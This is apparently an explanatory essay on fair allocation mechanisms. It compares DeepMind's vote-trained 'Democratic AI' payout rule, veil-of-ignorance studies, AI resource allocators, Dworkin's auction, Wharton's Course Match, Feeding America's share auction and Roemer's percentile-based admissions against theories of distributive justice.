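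People responded roughly as this arithmetic predicts. In a first experiment with 756 players, Koster and colleagues found that contributions fell over ten rounds under strict equality, while under the libertarian rule the player with 10 coins paid in more as the game went on. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poor players soon learned to contribute but the rich player's contributions stayed flat. She also paid in less when the others were poorer. If everyone pays in everything, she comes out ahead only when the others have more than 5 coins each. (When all endowments are equal, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian formulas give identical payouts.)

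The rule that removes most of the effect of the draw also gives the richest player the least reason to contribute, so the poor players lose part of the fund. This is a problem for luck egalitarians. Rawls's difference principle would allow the richest player a larger payout if that brought in enough extra coins to leave the poor players better off.

### Training a rule to win votes

The researchers first looked for the strongest rival by building a family of rules with two adjustable weights. One weight, *w*, sets how much a player's payout depends on her own contribution rather than the average of the others'. The other, *v*, sets how much contributions count as shares of endowment rather than as numbers of coins. The libertarian rule has *w* = 1 and *v* = 0, and the liberal egalitarian rule has both at 1. Setting *w* to a quarter gives strict equality.

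Training an AI system with live players would have taken too long, so the team used data from about 4,000 pilot participants to train neural networks that imitate people. Each network predicted how many coins a player would pay in next. The simulated players also voted on rules. They were more likely to choose a rule the more it had paid them relative to their endowments, because this best predicted human votes in the pilot data. The liberal egalitarian rule won a tournament in which the simulated players voted on rules from the family.

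The AI system then played millions of simulated games against that winner. In each round it received the four endowments and contributions and set the fraction of the fund each player would get. It was trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes a system more likely to repeat choices that score well. Here the score was votes. The designers gave it no memory of earlier rounds, so it could not penalise players for what they had done before, and they made it treat all four seats alike.

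New human players then tried the AI rule and one alternative for ten rounds each, in varying order, and voted for one of them. If three of the four players in a group chose a rule, the group had a 75 per cent chance of playing a final paid block under it, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The AI rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against strict equality, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule.

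The last margin is small, and it disappeared in the games with the most inequality. When the poor players had 2 or 4 coins, the AI rule got 47.4 per cent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is not reliably different from half. The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) reports the two conditions separately. The AI rule won 51.8 per cent when the poor players had 4 coins and 43.5 per cent when they had 2, although simulated voters had given it 51.3 per cent in the 2-coin condition. Its clearest win over the liberal egalitarian rule, 64.5 per cent, came when all four players had 10 coins, so there was no unchosen disadvantage to correct.

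### Pay by share of means, with a threshold

The AI rule is mostly liberal egalitarian, since it pays players according to the share of their endowment that they contribute, but it gives almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. A rich player who contributed 2 of her 10 coins would get a small payout under the liberal egalitarian formula and next to nothing under the AI rule. This gives her a reason to reach the threshold and assures the others that they are not supporting someone who holds back.

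The threshold makes the rule harsher than luck egalitarianism requires, because someone who contributes 40 per cent of her means gets almost nothing while someone who contributes 60 per cent does well. The reason for the threshold is its effect on behaviour. Desert theorists would object to it, as they would to large prizes for narrow wins.

To test whether they needed human data at all, the researchers also trained a second AI rule on simulated players who cared only about their own returns. In each round, these players raised or lowered their contributions, whichever would have earned them more if nobody else changed theirs. They voted as the imitation players did. When endowments were unequal, the resulting rule gave most of the fund to the three poor players and little to the rich one.

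Real rich players quickly stopped contributing, which left a smaller fund for everyone, including the poor. The system favoured the poor because they have three votes out of four, and a coin matters five times as much to the vote of a player with 2 coins as to that of a player with 10. The simulated rich players presumably kept contributing for longer, so the system never learned how much favouring the majority would shrink the fund. Overall, 57.2 per cent of 736 people preferred the rule trained on imitations of human players. There was no reliable difference between the two rules when endowments were equal, so the selfish model did worse only when they were unequal.

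The AI Economist, a better-known project, has the same weakness. It learned to set taxes in a simulated economy of self-interested agents, and arrived at marginal rates above 50 per cent for everyone and up to 80 per cent for people on lower incomes. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) doubt that any electorate would accept these rates.

People did no better than the AI rule when they set the payouts themselves. The team trained 61 former players as referees and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In games with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, 62.4 per cent of players preferred the AI rule to the human referee. The referees were reluctant to give the rich player a low payout, and they gave too little to poor players who had contributed most of what they had. Unlike the AI system, they could remember who had behaved badly in earlier rounds, but they had practised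 on only a few games.

### Does a share of endowment measure effort?

In a blog post about the experiment, Koster and colleagues ask whether two investors who put in equal amounts should get the same return if one gives everything she has and the other only a fraction. Many people would say no. The liberal egalitarian formula quantifies that answer, much as Vallentyne compares what Able and Infirm produce with the most that each could have produced.

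But *s* partly measures incentives. In the example, each poor player has an *s* of 1 and the rich player has 0.5, so the formula treats each poor player as having done twice as much. Yet each poor player gained 3 coins by paying in, while the rich player lost 2.5. If effort means giving something up for the group, only the rich player made any. The rule makes contributing profitable for the poor and costly for the rich, then treats the resulting difference in behaviour as a difference in responsibility. The measure of effort therefore still reflects some of the luck in the original endowments. Comparing players only with others who had the same endowment would avoid this, but a group of four has just one rich player, so there is no one to compare her with.

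Outside the game, the same measure could be unfair to the poor. Players don't need their coins for rent, but a household that spends nine-tenths of its income on food and housing cannot contribute half, and the AI rule would treat it like a free rider. An allocator could count only the money left after necessities, but would then have to decide what is necessary. Cara has nothing to contribute, so her share would again be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

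The measure also depends on knowing what people have. In the game, the computer hands out the coins, so it knows each player's endowment. Suppose the rich player could hide 5 of her 10 coins. Her contribution of 5 would then look like everything she had, and her liberal egalitarian payout would rise from 2.5 to 4.4, at the expense of the poor players. Hiding coins wouldn't change her payout under the libertarian rule, which uses only what each player paid in.

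### What a majority vote can justify

Koster and colleagues defend the use of votes by arguing that AI researchers may be biased or unrepresentative, and that societies already settle such disagreements by majority vote. Their players had also experienced both rules directly and had money at stake, which is more than most voters or survey respondents have.

However, players voted mainly for what was good for themselves. Whichever rival the AI's rule faced, players' payouts relative to their endowments predicted their votes, and adding other players' payouts or the Gini coefficient to the team's statistical model made it fit less well. In a questionnaire, players' views on which rule was fairer and which would do better for everyone also predicted their votes, but much less strongly than their views on which would be better for themselves. Spectators who divide strangers' earnings give better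 evidence about what people think is fair.

The poor were also always in the majority. The researchers chose this because it resembles real income distributions, and they acknowledge that majority voting can sacrifice a minority. They did not test three rich players against one poor one. In that case, correcting for the poor player's bad luck would do less to help a system win votes, though her claim to compensation would be just as strong.

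Even in the actual game, the system trained on human behaviour learned to limit what it took from the rich player because she could stop paying in, rather than on principle. This favours claimants who have something to withhold, but would do nothing for a minority with neither votes nor coins. The researchers suggest building protection for minorities into the training objective, as constitutions build it into law. Somebody would then have to choose those protections by some means other than the vote.

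Political theorists also object to the name "Democratic AI". In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) call the method experimental economics combined with machine learning. They argue that democracy also involves leadership, organised groups and deliberation in which people may change their minds, and that a system that adds up existing preferences leaves no room for that. Players in the DeepMind game could not read the rules they were voting on and had to work them out from their payouts. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several members of the original team, later accepted that votes alone provide only a limited version of democracy. The original team had already said that their results do not support government by AI.

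Researchers have removed one part of their own influence, the choice of rival rules. In *HCMD-zero* (2022), the system starts with a random rule, and people play two games under it and vote for one of them. Chance makes the two games differ, so the researchers can use the votes to decide which way to adjust the rule, and they then repeat the process. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, after about seven cycles the rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. The search therefore depends less on the designers' ideas, but the voters still know which position they hold.

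### Choosing before knowing one's position

Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they will have, so that they cannot tailor the principles to suit themselves. In the worked example, somebody behind the veil with an equal chance of being any of the four players would expect 4.4 coins from the fund under all three rules, if contributions stayed the same. Her choice would therefore depend on how the rules change contributions and on how much she minds inequality or risk.

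In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel suggested using the veil of ignorance to choose principles for AI. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested this in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of different density. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. In half of the design, they learned which field was theirs only after choosing. The other group members were computer programs, but only participants in the fourth study knew this.

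In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil. The effect was smaller in two much larger studies, with odds 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. It also appeared in the fourth study, where participants knew that their choice could not help another human being. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the outcomes. The effect was then no longer statistically significant, so the veil may work partly by getting people to think about words such as "disadvantaged".

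Many people kept to their choice after the veil was lifted. The researchers gave participants a new field and asked what they would choose in another, hypothetical round. In the second study, some who had chosen to help the worst-off would now have gained by switching. In this group, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil repeated their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position all along. People who had chosen the largest total were much less likely to repeat their choice, and only 29 per cent of the veil group did so when it would hurt them.

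Caution about risk would also lead people to protect the worst-off, since they might be the worst-off themselves. But in the first study, attitudes to risk explained only 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 51.2 per cent for whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice. The second figure probably overstates the role of fairness, because people gave their explanations after choosing and may have been justifying their choice.

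This evidence bears more directly on justice than the votes in the DeepMind game, but it covers less of the dispute. Fields were assigned at random, and neither principle took account of how hard anyone worked, so participants who helped the worst-off could have done so for Rawlsian or luck egalitarian reasons. They also could not choose a compromise between the two principles. In an earlier experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, groups behind a veil of ignorance most often agreed to maximise overall income while guaranteeing a minimum. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated that experiment with groups of AI agents, which favoured the same principle even more uniformly. The agents' judgments varied with the underlying model and the language of their instructions, so they are a poor substitute for asking people.

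### When today's payout is tomorrow's endowment

The DeepMind game was small, and players could easily recover from a bad round. They came from crowdsourcing sites in the UK and the United States, played for less than half an hour and earned at most £8. More importantly, everyone received a fresh endowment in every round. A player who got nothing back for contributing too little could contribute more in the next round, whereas people who lose a loan or a job often lose the means of doing better.

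Several of the same researchers later studied a game without this safety net in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025). Four players depend on a pool of 200 units. The allocator gives them units from the pool, and they keep some and return the rest. The returned units grow by 40 per cent, but the pool cannot exceed 200. The game ends early if the pool runs out.

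Equal allocation usually led to free riding and collapse, and all four players were still active at the end in only 5 per cent of games. Allocating in proportion to what each player had last returned kept 60 per cent of games going for all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still active. Under this rule, a player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, so she had nothing to return and was permanently excluded.

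Players earned about 150 per cent more under an AI allocator trained to maximise their total earnings, with no reference to votes, than under proportional allocation. The Gini coefficient of their earnings was just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4. The allocator still punished people who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full.

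The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates this. It divides a fraction (*R*/200)<sup>22</sup> of the allocation equally, where *R* is the size of the pool, and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. The rule divides about a tenth equally when the pool holds 180 units, about a third when it holds 190, and everything when it is full at 200. The simple rule earned players about as much as the first AI allocator, with less inequality. A retrained allocator later earned them more, but players still preferred the simple rule and thought it fairer and easier to understand. Players under the simple rule were told how it worked, while those under the AI allocator were told only its goal, which may explain some of the preference.

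*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extends the problem to networks of overlapping pools, using only simulated players. Equal allocation again drove cooperation to almost nothing. Proportional allocation sustained it at about 50%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65, and a trained allocator raised it to nearly 100%, with a Gini of about 0.3. The best policy protected players with few connections from poverty, rewarded those in the middle for contributing, and redistributed some of the gains of the best-connected. Nobody has yet tested this policy on people, and it may not work as well with them. The rule that drove rich players out of the fund in DeepMind's study had also worked well in simulation.

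## Auctions with equal or need-based budgets

The DeepMind game corrected for players' unequal endowments in its payouts. An allocator can instead make the correction beforehand, by giving people budgets in an artificial currency and letting them bid for what they want. If the budgets are fair, the allocator doesn't have to adjust the results. Two large systems work this way. Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, gives its students nearly equal budgets to bid for courses. Feeding America, a charity that supplies more than 200 regional food banks, gives bigger budgets to those that serve more poor people.

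### Equal clamshells

The philosophical model for both is Dworkin's 1981 thought experiment. Shipwreck survivors on a desert island divide clamshells equally and use them to bid for everything the island contains. As Brown (2010) explains in *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*, the auction succeeds when the result passes Dworkin's envy test, meaning that no survivor prefers another's bundle of goods to their own.

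Suppose the island has 12 fish and 8 coconuts, and two survivors, Mia and Leo, have 120 clamshells each. Mia values a fish at 3 points and a coconut at 1. Leo values a fish at 1 and a coconut at 2. The auctioneer starts by charging 12 clamshells for a fish or a coconut. Mia then wants 10 fish and Leo wants 10 coconuts, so there are two fish too many and two coconuts too few. The auctioneer lowers the price of fish and raises the price of coconuts. At 10 clamshells for a fish and 15 for a coconut, Mia buys all the fish, Leo buys all the coconuts, and both have spent all their clamshells.

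Mia's fish are worth 36 points to her and Leo's coconuts are worth 16 to him. Halving each pile would have given them 22 and 14. Neither envies the other, because both bundles cost 120 clamshells and each could have bought the other's. Economists call this a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, and Hal Varian proposed it as a standard of fairness in 1974. It requires prices at which everyone gets the best bundle they can afford and demand for each good equals supply. *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* (2019) explains that in markets like this one, the equilibrium also maximizes the product of people's utilities. Here the product is 576, compared with 308 for halving the piles.

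More than one division can pass the envy test. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of Pomona College course notes, gives an example with two bidders and two possible price lists. Neither bidder envies the other under either list, but each bidder's satisfaction depends on which list is used, and Dworkin's theory gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Equal budgets also don't give people equal benefits. In an example from *Competitive Equilibria with Unequal Budgets* (2021), two people share one resource, and the second gets 99 times as much benefit from any amount of it as the first. With equal tokens, each buys half, which gives them utilities of 0.5 and 49.5. They would benefit equally only if the first person had 99 times as many tokens as the second. Dworkin would not give her more tokens if she had expensive tastes. But if she benefits less because she is ill, equal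 budgets don't compensate her for that bad brute luck.

### When people have to work

The survivors can't bid for good eyesight or a talent for farming. Once they start producing things, the envy test has to compare packages of work and goods, as it did for Ana and Ben. Brown retells Dworkin's story of Adrian, who is a far more productive farmer than Claude.

Suppose Adrian can produce 10 units of extra food an hour and Claude can produce 1. Each has 8 hours a day to work or rest. A free hour is worth 6 units of food to Adrian and 3 to Claude. It is then efficient for Adrian to farm all day and for Claude to rest, which leaves 80 units to divide. Adrian will envy Claude's free day unless he gets at least 48 more units than Claude. Claude will envy Adrian's food unless the gap is 24 or less, so no division of the 80 units prevents envy on both sides.

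Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler showed more generally in 1974 that when people differ in productivity, there may be no division that is both efficient and envy-free. Whether one exists depends on tastes as well as talent. A gap of exactly 48 would work if Claude also valued a free hour at 6 units, but an allocator can't count on people having tastes that make such a division possible.

| Arrangement | Adrian, who farms all day | Claude, who rests all day | Envy |
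|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps what he produces | 80 units | 0 units | Claude envies Adrian |
| They settle on a gap of 36 | 58 units | 22 units | Each envies the other |
| Their labour is in the auction | 44 units | 36 units | Adrian envies Claude |

In the last row, working time counts as one of the island's resources. Adrian's day is worth 80 units and Claude's is worth 8, so each man gets a budget of 44. Claude buys his own day for 8 and has 36 left for food. Adrian can't afford his own day. He would have to pay 10 units for each free hour, so he farms from morning to night and ends up with little more food than Claude.

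Dworkin calls this the slavery of the talented. Adrian might prefer to write poetry, even bad poetry, but his skill makes his time too expensive for him. Dworkin therefore keeps talents out of the auction. He thinks including them would fail the envy test, and Brown adds that it would deny Adrian the liberty to work out what makes his life worthwhile.

Brown cites a less sympathetic suggestion, that Adrian's wish for free time is just another expensive taste. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) disputes that the talented would envy the untalented in such an auction, and concludes that Dworkin's alternative leaves an inequality that egalitarians can't justify. With the numbers above, Adrian does envy Claude, but the objection to the alternative has merit, because leaving labour out of the auction brings back the first row of the table, in which Claude has nothing.

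### Insurance that nobody bought

Dworkin addresses lack of talent by extending the hypothetical insurance he uses for disability. The policy that survivors with equal clamshells would have bought on average then serves as a model for real taxes and benefits.

The payout is the insured income minus what the person could earn. If the survivors insure for 20 units a day, Claude receives 12, because he could make 8. Adrian gets nothing even if he writes poetry all day, because he could have made 80. The insurer assumes a claimant can earn the insured amount until he proves otherwise, for instance by showing that he looked for such work and couldn't get it. He must then prove that he can't earn the next income level down, and so on until he reaches one he can earn.

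The premium depends on actual earnings. A fixed premium would bring back the slavery problem, because someone who insured for a film star's income and turned out to have a film star's talent could pay only by acting full time. Dworkin thinks people would prefer to pay a percentage of their income that rises as they earn more, and he defends progressive income tax on this basis. With only two people on the island, Adrian has to fund Claude's 12 units, which is 15 per cent of his income if he farms all day. Because more cover means higher premiums, Dworkin expects prudent people to insure for a decent standard of living but not for the average income.

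Claude still envies Adrian, who has 68 units after paying the premium. Dworkin accepts this because both men faced the same risk beforehand. Some egalitarians think justice requires removing the envy that remains afterwards. In *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, by Williams and Otsuka, Williams defends the insurance approach against this view, partly because it offers a way to set compensation without imposing unreasonable costs on the better-off.

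Brown objects that premiums and payouts treat effort differently. In his example, Jane and John both insure for an income at the thirtieth percentile. Jane could earn at the eightieth. If she takes an easier job, she pays a lower premium, and she can work part time and still live decently. John can earn exactly the insured amount if he works as hard as he can, so he gets no payout, and if he cuts his hours he falls below a decent income. Dworkin's rules protect talented people from having to work as hard as they can in one kind of job, but they don't protect John from having to do so.

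Nobody chose the insurance policy. In Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023), a later version of the course notes, an imagined critic asks how insurance he never bought can turn his brute luck into option luck. The notes add that an average policy might not cover what a disabled person needs. Nozick compares taxing earnings from labour to forced labour, and Adrian, who pays the tax, could object that he never agreed to a premium. The comparison seems too strong because Adrian can reduce the tax by working less. But the insurance argument does not show that he consented to the tax. It shows at most that he might reasonably have accepted it before he knew he could farm.

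### Nearly equal budgets for courses

A course allocator can avoid most of the trouble with labour because it only allocates seats, but it can't split a seat between students. If two students with identical budgets want the last seat, then at any price either both can afford it or neither can. *Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes* (2017) uses this kind of case to show that an equilibrium may not exist. In 2011 the economist Eric Budish proposed making budgets slightly unequal. If one student has 5,001 tokens and the other has 5,002, only the second can afford a price between the two.

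*Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of this that Wharton began using in 2013. About 1,700 students choose from up to 350 courses a semester. They rate each course from 0 to 100 and can add or subtract points for getting two particular courses together. Second-year students get 5,000 tokens plus a random tie-breaker of at most 80, and first-years get smaller budgets. The program then searches for token prices at which courses fill without exceeding their capacity, and gives each student the highest-rated schedule that fits within their budget.

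Finding those prices for spring 2014 took seven servers 48 hours, during which they solved 4.5 billion small optimisation problems. The first set of prices usually leaves some courses too full, so the program raises the prices of those courses until none is over capacity. This creates empty seats in other courses, and students then get 10 per cent more tokens to spend on those seats. Second-years choose before first-years, and within each year the students with the smallest tie-breakers go first.

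A tie-breaker is brute luck, but its effect is small. In Budish's theory, if a student envies someone with nearly the same budget, removing one course from that person's schedule would end the envy. She can envy only people with luckier tie-breakers, a property that Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) discuss in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*.

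Before 2013, Wharton students placed their own bids for courses in an auction that used artificial money. Budish, Cachon and colleagues compared the auction's last year with the first year of Course Match.

| Measure | Old auction | Course Match |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient among second-years, fall | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Gini coefficient among second-years, spring | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Second-years with none of the 20 most expensive courses, fall | 32% | 13% |
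| Second-years with three or more of those courses, fall | 5% | 0% |
| Students satisfied with their schedule | 45% | 64% |
| Students who thought the allocation fair | 28% | 65% |

The Gini coefficients are the weakest evidence in the table. They measure a schedule's value by the total price of its courses, so a student who gets every course she wants appears badly off if those courses are unpopular. The survey results are more direct, but they come from two different years of students, and satisfaction with the old auction had already been falling. Other schools seem to have been persuaded, since *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024) reports that several business schools have replaced bidding with Budish's mechanism.

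Luck egalitarians should like the change for another reason. Under the old auction, a student who misjudged how others would bid could end up with no courses and plenty of unspent tokens. Course Match in effect bids for her after the prices are known, so her schedule depends on what she wants and hardly at all on her skill at guessing others' bids. The larger budgets for second-years are also fairly easy to defend, since first-years can expect the same advantage a year later.

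But the system cannot distinguish a preference from a constraint. A student who has to collect a child at four o'clock gives the late courses a zero, just like a student who dislikes evenings. If the morning courses are popular and expensive, her 5,000 tokens buy less of what she can use. A luck egalitarian would give her more tokens, at least if she is not responsible for the constraint. In Course Match, as in many other methods, fairness depends only on what the allocator hands out. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (2026) finds that most research on fair division ignores how well off people are before the allocation, and proposes equalising how well off they are after it.

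A libertarian would have little to object to, because the seats are Wharton's to distribute and students accept its terms when they enrol. Students can't sell their seats to each other for dollars, which blocks some exchanges that both sides would want, but owners may attach such conditions to what they give. A desert theorist would have more reason to complain, because a student with excellent grades gets no more tokens than one who barely passes.

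### Larger budgets for food banks in need

Until 2005, Feeding America offered each truckload of donated food to the food bank at the top of a queue. A bank's place depended on how much food it had been offered relative to its Goal Factor, a measure based on the number of poor people in its area and how often people at different incomes use food banks. The queue was meant to give each client the same number of pounds of food. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) finds that it achieved this almost exactly, since a bank with a 1 per cent higher Goal Factor received 1.01 per cent more food.

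When Feeding America allocated food through a queue, it often offered food banks the wrong food. It once offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food that banks received and knew little about the rest. A bank that refused a load still lost its turn, so it had a reason to accept food that another bank needed more.

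Canice Prendergast, a Chicago economist, worked with the group that designed the replacement. The group rejected real money because food banks in the poorest areas might also be the worst at raising it. Many food bank directors distrusted markets altogether. One of them, John Arnold, told Prendergast that he ran a food bank because he was a socialist, but he later became one of the new system's keenest users.

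Under that system, banks bid for truckloads with an artificial currency called shares. Each bank's first budget was proportional to its Goal Factor. Every midnight, Feeding America returns the shares spent that day to all the banks in the same proportions. If the banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, a bank with 2 per cent of the total Goal Factor gets 200. Smaller banks can borrow shares without interest or bid jointly for part of a truckload. A bank can also bid a negative price for food that nobody wants and receive shares for taking it. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reports that the auction still runs twice a day.

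The bids showed large differences in what banks needed. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Banks with good local donors spent their shares on small amounts of expensive food and often left some shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. Prendergast estimates that the "food poor" banks got 66 per cent more of the cheaper foods and 10 per cent more of the expensive ones than under the queue. But he had no data on what was in the banks' warehouses, so he had to infer which ones were food poor from what they bought.

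Prendergast's later paper, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), estimates the gain from reallocating food at 21 per cent of its value, or $115 million a year. Small food banks received 72 per cent more pounds of food per client than large ones. Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds, but Prendergast says in a 2015 draft with the same title that it is hard to tell how much of the rise the new system caused.

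Altmann, an economist who did not design the system, reached an even more favourable result in *Choice by Design*. He used bids from 2014 to 2017 to estimate what each bank needed at different times, then simulated the old queue. He found that replacing the queue with the auction helped banks as much as a 32.7 per cent increase in food would have. On average, 87.9 per cent of banks did better under the auction, and none did statistically significantly worse. About half of the gain came from offering many loads at once, so that banks could see what else was available before committing. These figures depend on his model of how banks would have behaved in the queue, but they are evidence against the fear that any market would favour the strong.

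### Whose starting position counts

Neither system adjusts the market's results to make them fairer. Feeding America set up a committee to give extra shares to any food bank in unusual difficulty, but Prendergast reported in 2017 that no bank had ever applied to it. The systems set budgets differently. Wharton gives every student in a group the same number of tokens, whatever her circumstances, while Feeding America gives more shares to a bank that serves a poorer population, so a bank does not get less food because it is in a place where raising money is hard.

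The contrast looks smaller if the claimants are the hungry people rather than the food banks. A bank with twice as many clients gets about twice as many shares, so the shares per client are roughly equal. The budgets are then close to Dworkin's clamshells, with each food bank bidding on behalf of the people it feeds. Although the budgets compensate a bank for having many clients, they do nothing for a client whose local bank has little food.

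This is consistent with Nozick's theory. He denies that a state may impose distribution by need, but donors are free to give food to a charity that distributes it that way. He would also approve of how Feeding America respects donors' wishes, since food that a company gives to a particular bank stays out of the auction. The midnight redistribution doesn't take back what anyone bought, so a bank that spent 1,000 shares on pasta keeps the pasta. In the draft, one director is delighted to realise that if Los Angeles spent a huge number of shares on frozen chicken, the other banks would get those shares that night.

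A luck egalitarian will approve of the larger budgets but think that they correct for too little, because the Goal Factor leaves out local donors. Altmann estimates that banks' access to these donors varies by a factor of 30. According to the draft, the designers considered adjusting budgets for the presence of large food companies in an area, but staff and directors kept finding exceptions, such as a bank that was close to a big distributor and still short of food. Instead, they put a 10 per cent tax on food that banks resell through the auction, assuming that a bank with food to sell probably has more than enough.

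That tax is a crude measure of luck. A bank may have spare food because there happens to be a warehouse next door, or because its director spent years persuading companies to donate. If the banks are the claimants, the director deserves some credit for those donations, and reducing her budget would give her less reason to seek them. If the clients are the claimants, her effort is as much a matter of luck as the warehouse, because they did not choose their director. A luck egalitarian would therefore count everything the bank gets from local donors when setting its budget. But the bank would then lose shares for every donor it found, which could leave less food for clients overall.

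*Targeting Without Transfers* (2026) suggests a way to get more food to the neediest food banks without measuring their stocks. Feeding America could let a bank get more food for its shares if the bank gave up some choice over which food it received. A bank with empty shelves would probably accept, while one that only wanted cereal would keep bidding on individual items. Banks would reveal their need by how much choice they were willing to give up, and directors would have less to lose by finding new donors.

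## University admission by rank within a school or neighbourhood

Wharton's students bid with nearly equal budgets, but only after the school has admitted them. Admission is harder to make fair, because an applicant's record reflects both how hard she worked and where she grew up. The economist John Roemer devised the best-known method for separating the two, and several public education systems use rules that resemble it.

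### Effort as a percentile

Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, asks a planner to list the circumstances for which society does not want to hold people responsible. The planner groups people with the same circumstances into types and ranks the members of each type by effort. A person's percentile within her type measures how hard she tried. Policy should then give people at the same percentile the same prospects, whatever their type.

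Roemer uses percentiles because the usual amount of effort differs between types. Pupils at well-funded schools tend to stay in education longer, and no individual pupil is responsible for that pattern. In his example, effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 units in an advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. Someone who puts in 1.25 units is therefore at the top of the disadvantaged type but only at the 25th percentile of the advantaged one.

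Planners can rarely observe effort, so Roemer assumes that, among people of the same type who face the same policy, those with better outcomes tried harder. A student whose test score is at the 60th percentile for her type therefore counts as at the 60th percentile for effort. This makes the method easy to apply, but it also counts anything missing from the list of circumstances, including talent and luck, as effort.

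Let *v*<sup>*t*</sup>(π, φ) be the outcome for people of type *t* at percentile π under policy φ. A single policy can rarely equalise outcomes at every percentile, so Roemer chooses the one that maximises

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> min<sub>*t*</sub> *v*<sup>*t*</sup>(π, φ) dπ

The formula takes only the outcome of the worst-performing type at each percentile, then averages these outcomes across percentiles. It is not designed to narrow the gaps between percentiles, because Roemer attributes those gaps to effort.

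The method can lead to very unequal treatment. Roemer and the economist Julian Betts applied it to American men who were at school in the late 1960s, when spending averaged about $2,500 a pupil. To equalise their opportunity to earn, schools would have had to spend $5,360 on each boy whose better-educated parent had at most eight years of schooling, and $1,110 on each boy with a parent who had been to college. They estimated that average wages would have risen by 2.6 per cent.

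### A version for machine learning

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, adapt the method to a predictive model *h*, a program that has learned from past cases to make decisions about new ones. They call the model fair in the luck egalitarian sense if, for every percentile π and any two types *z* and *z′*,

*F*<sup>*h*</sup>(*u* | *Z* = *z*, Π = π) = *F*<sup>*h*</sup>(*u* | *Z* = *z′*, Π = π)

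Here *u* is the benefit a person gets from the model's decision, *F*<sup>*h*</sup> is the distribution of that benefit, *Z* is her type and Π is her percentile within that type. In words, two people at the same percentile within their different types must have the same chance of every possible benefit.

Their example treats years of education as effort and gender as the circumstance. Of the two women, Alice has 5 years and Anna has 3. Of the two men, Ben has 7 and Bob has 5. Rawls's fair equality of opportunity, as they formalise it, compares total years and so gives Alice and Bob the same job prospects. Roemer's method gives Alice the same prospects as Ben, because each ranks first within their gender. It may also give Bob worse prospects than Alice, although both studied for 5 years.

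Much depends on how a programmer defines *u*. In their simplest version, Heidari and colleagues define it as what a person actually gets minus what she should get, given the features she is accountable for. Suppose the top student at a poor school has a record that merits 0.6 on some scale, and the top student at a rich school has one that merits 0.9. Equalising the differences would leave the first student 0.3 behind the second. Roemer wants to close this kind of gap, so for admissions *u* has to be the place itself.

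Even then, a lottery among all applicants would satisfy the equation, because the equation compares only people at the same percentile. The university also has to add a rule that favours higher percentiles, such as a cut-off.

The equation is also too strict for most real models to satisfy, because it has so many percentiles to equalise. Heidari and colleagues therefore propose a compromise: maximise the average benefit of the worst-off type while keeping the model's error below a set limit. They point out that this doesn't require a measure of effort. That makes it easier to use, but it drops the part of Roemer's idea that concerns effort, because a model could score just as well by helping the least hard-working members of the worst-off type.

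### Two applicants

Suppose Rosa and Owen want the same university place. Rosa's test score of 1250 puts her at the 95th percentile of a poor school, while Owen's 1350 puts him at the 60th percentile of a rich one.

| Percentile within the school | Score at Rosa's school | Score at Owen's school |
|---|---|---|
| 60th | 1020 | 1350 (Owen) |
| 95th | 1250 (Rosa) | 1510 |

A university that ranks applicants by score places Owen above Rosa because he scored 100 points higher. Roemer's method treats Rosa like a student who scored 1510 at Owen's school, and Owen like a student who scored 1020 at Rosa's. If the university admits everyone above the 90th percentile of their own school, Rosa gets in and Owen doesn't. This approach is based on the compensation principle, that people who exert equal effort should end up equally well off whatever their circumstances. That principle can conflict with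 giving equal transfers to people in the same circumstances.

*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) recommends this kind of ranking for college admissions, but objects that it provides no way to choose between the best candidates of different types, which it likens to choosing between apples and oranges. That objection seems too strong, because Roemer does compare candidates across types when he counts equal percentiles as equal effort. His method only fails to break ties. If Rosa and the student with 1510 both want the last place, the university has to use a lottery or some other criterion.

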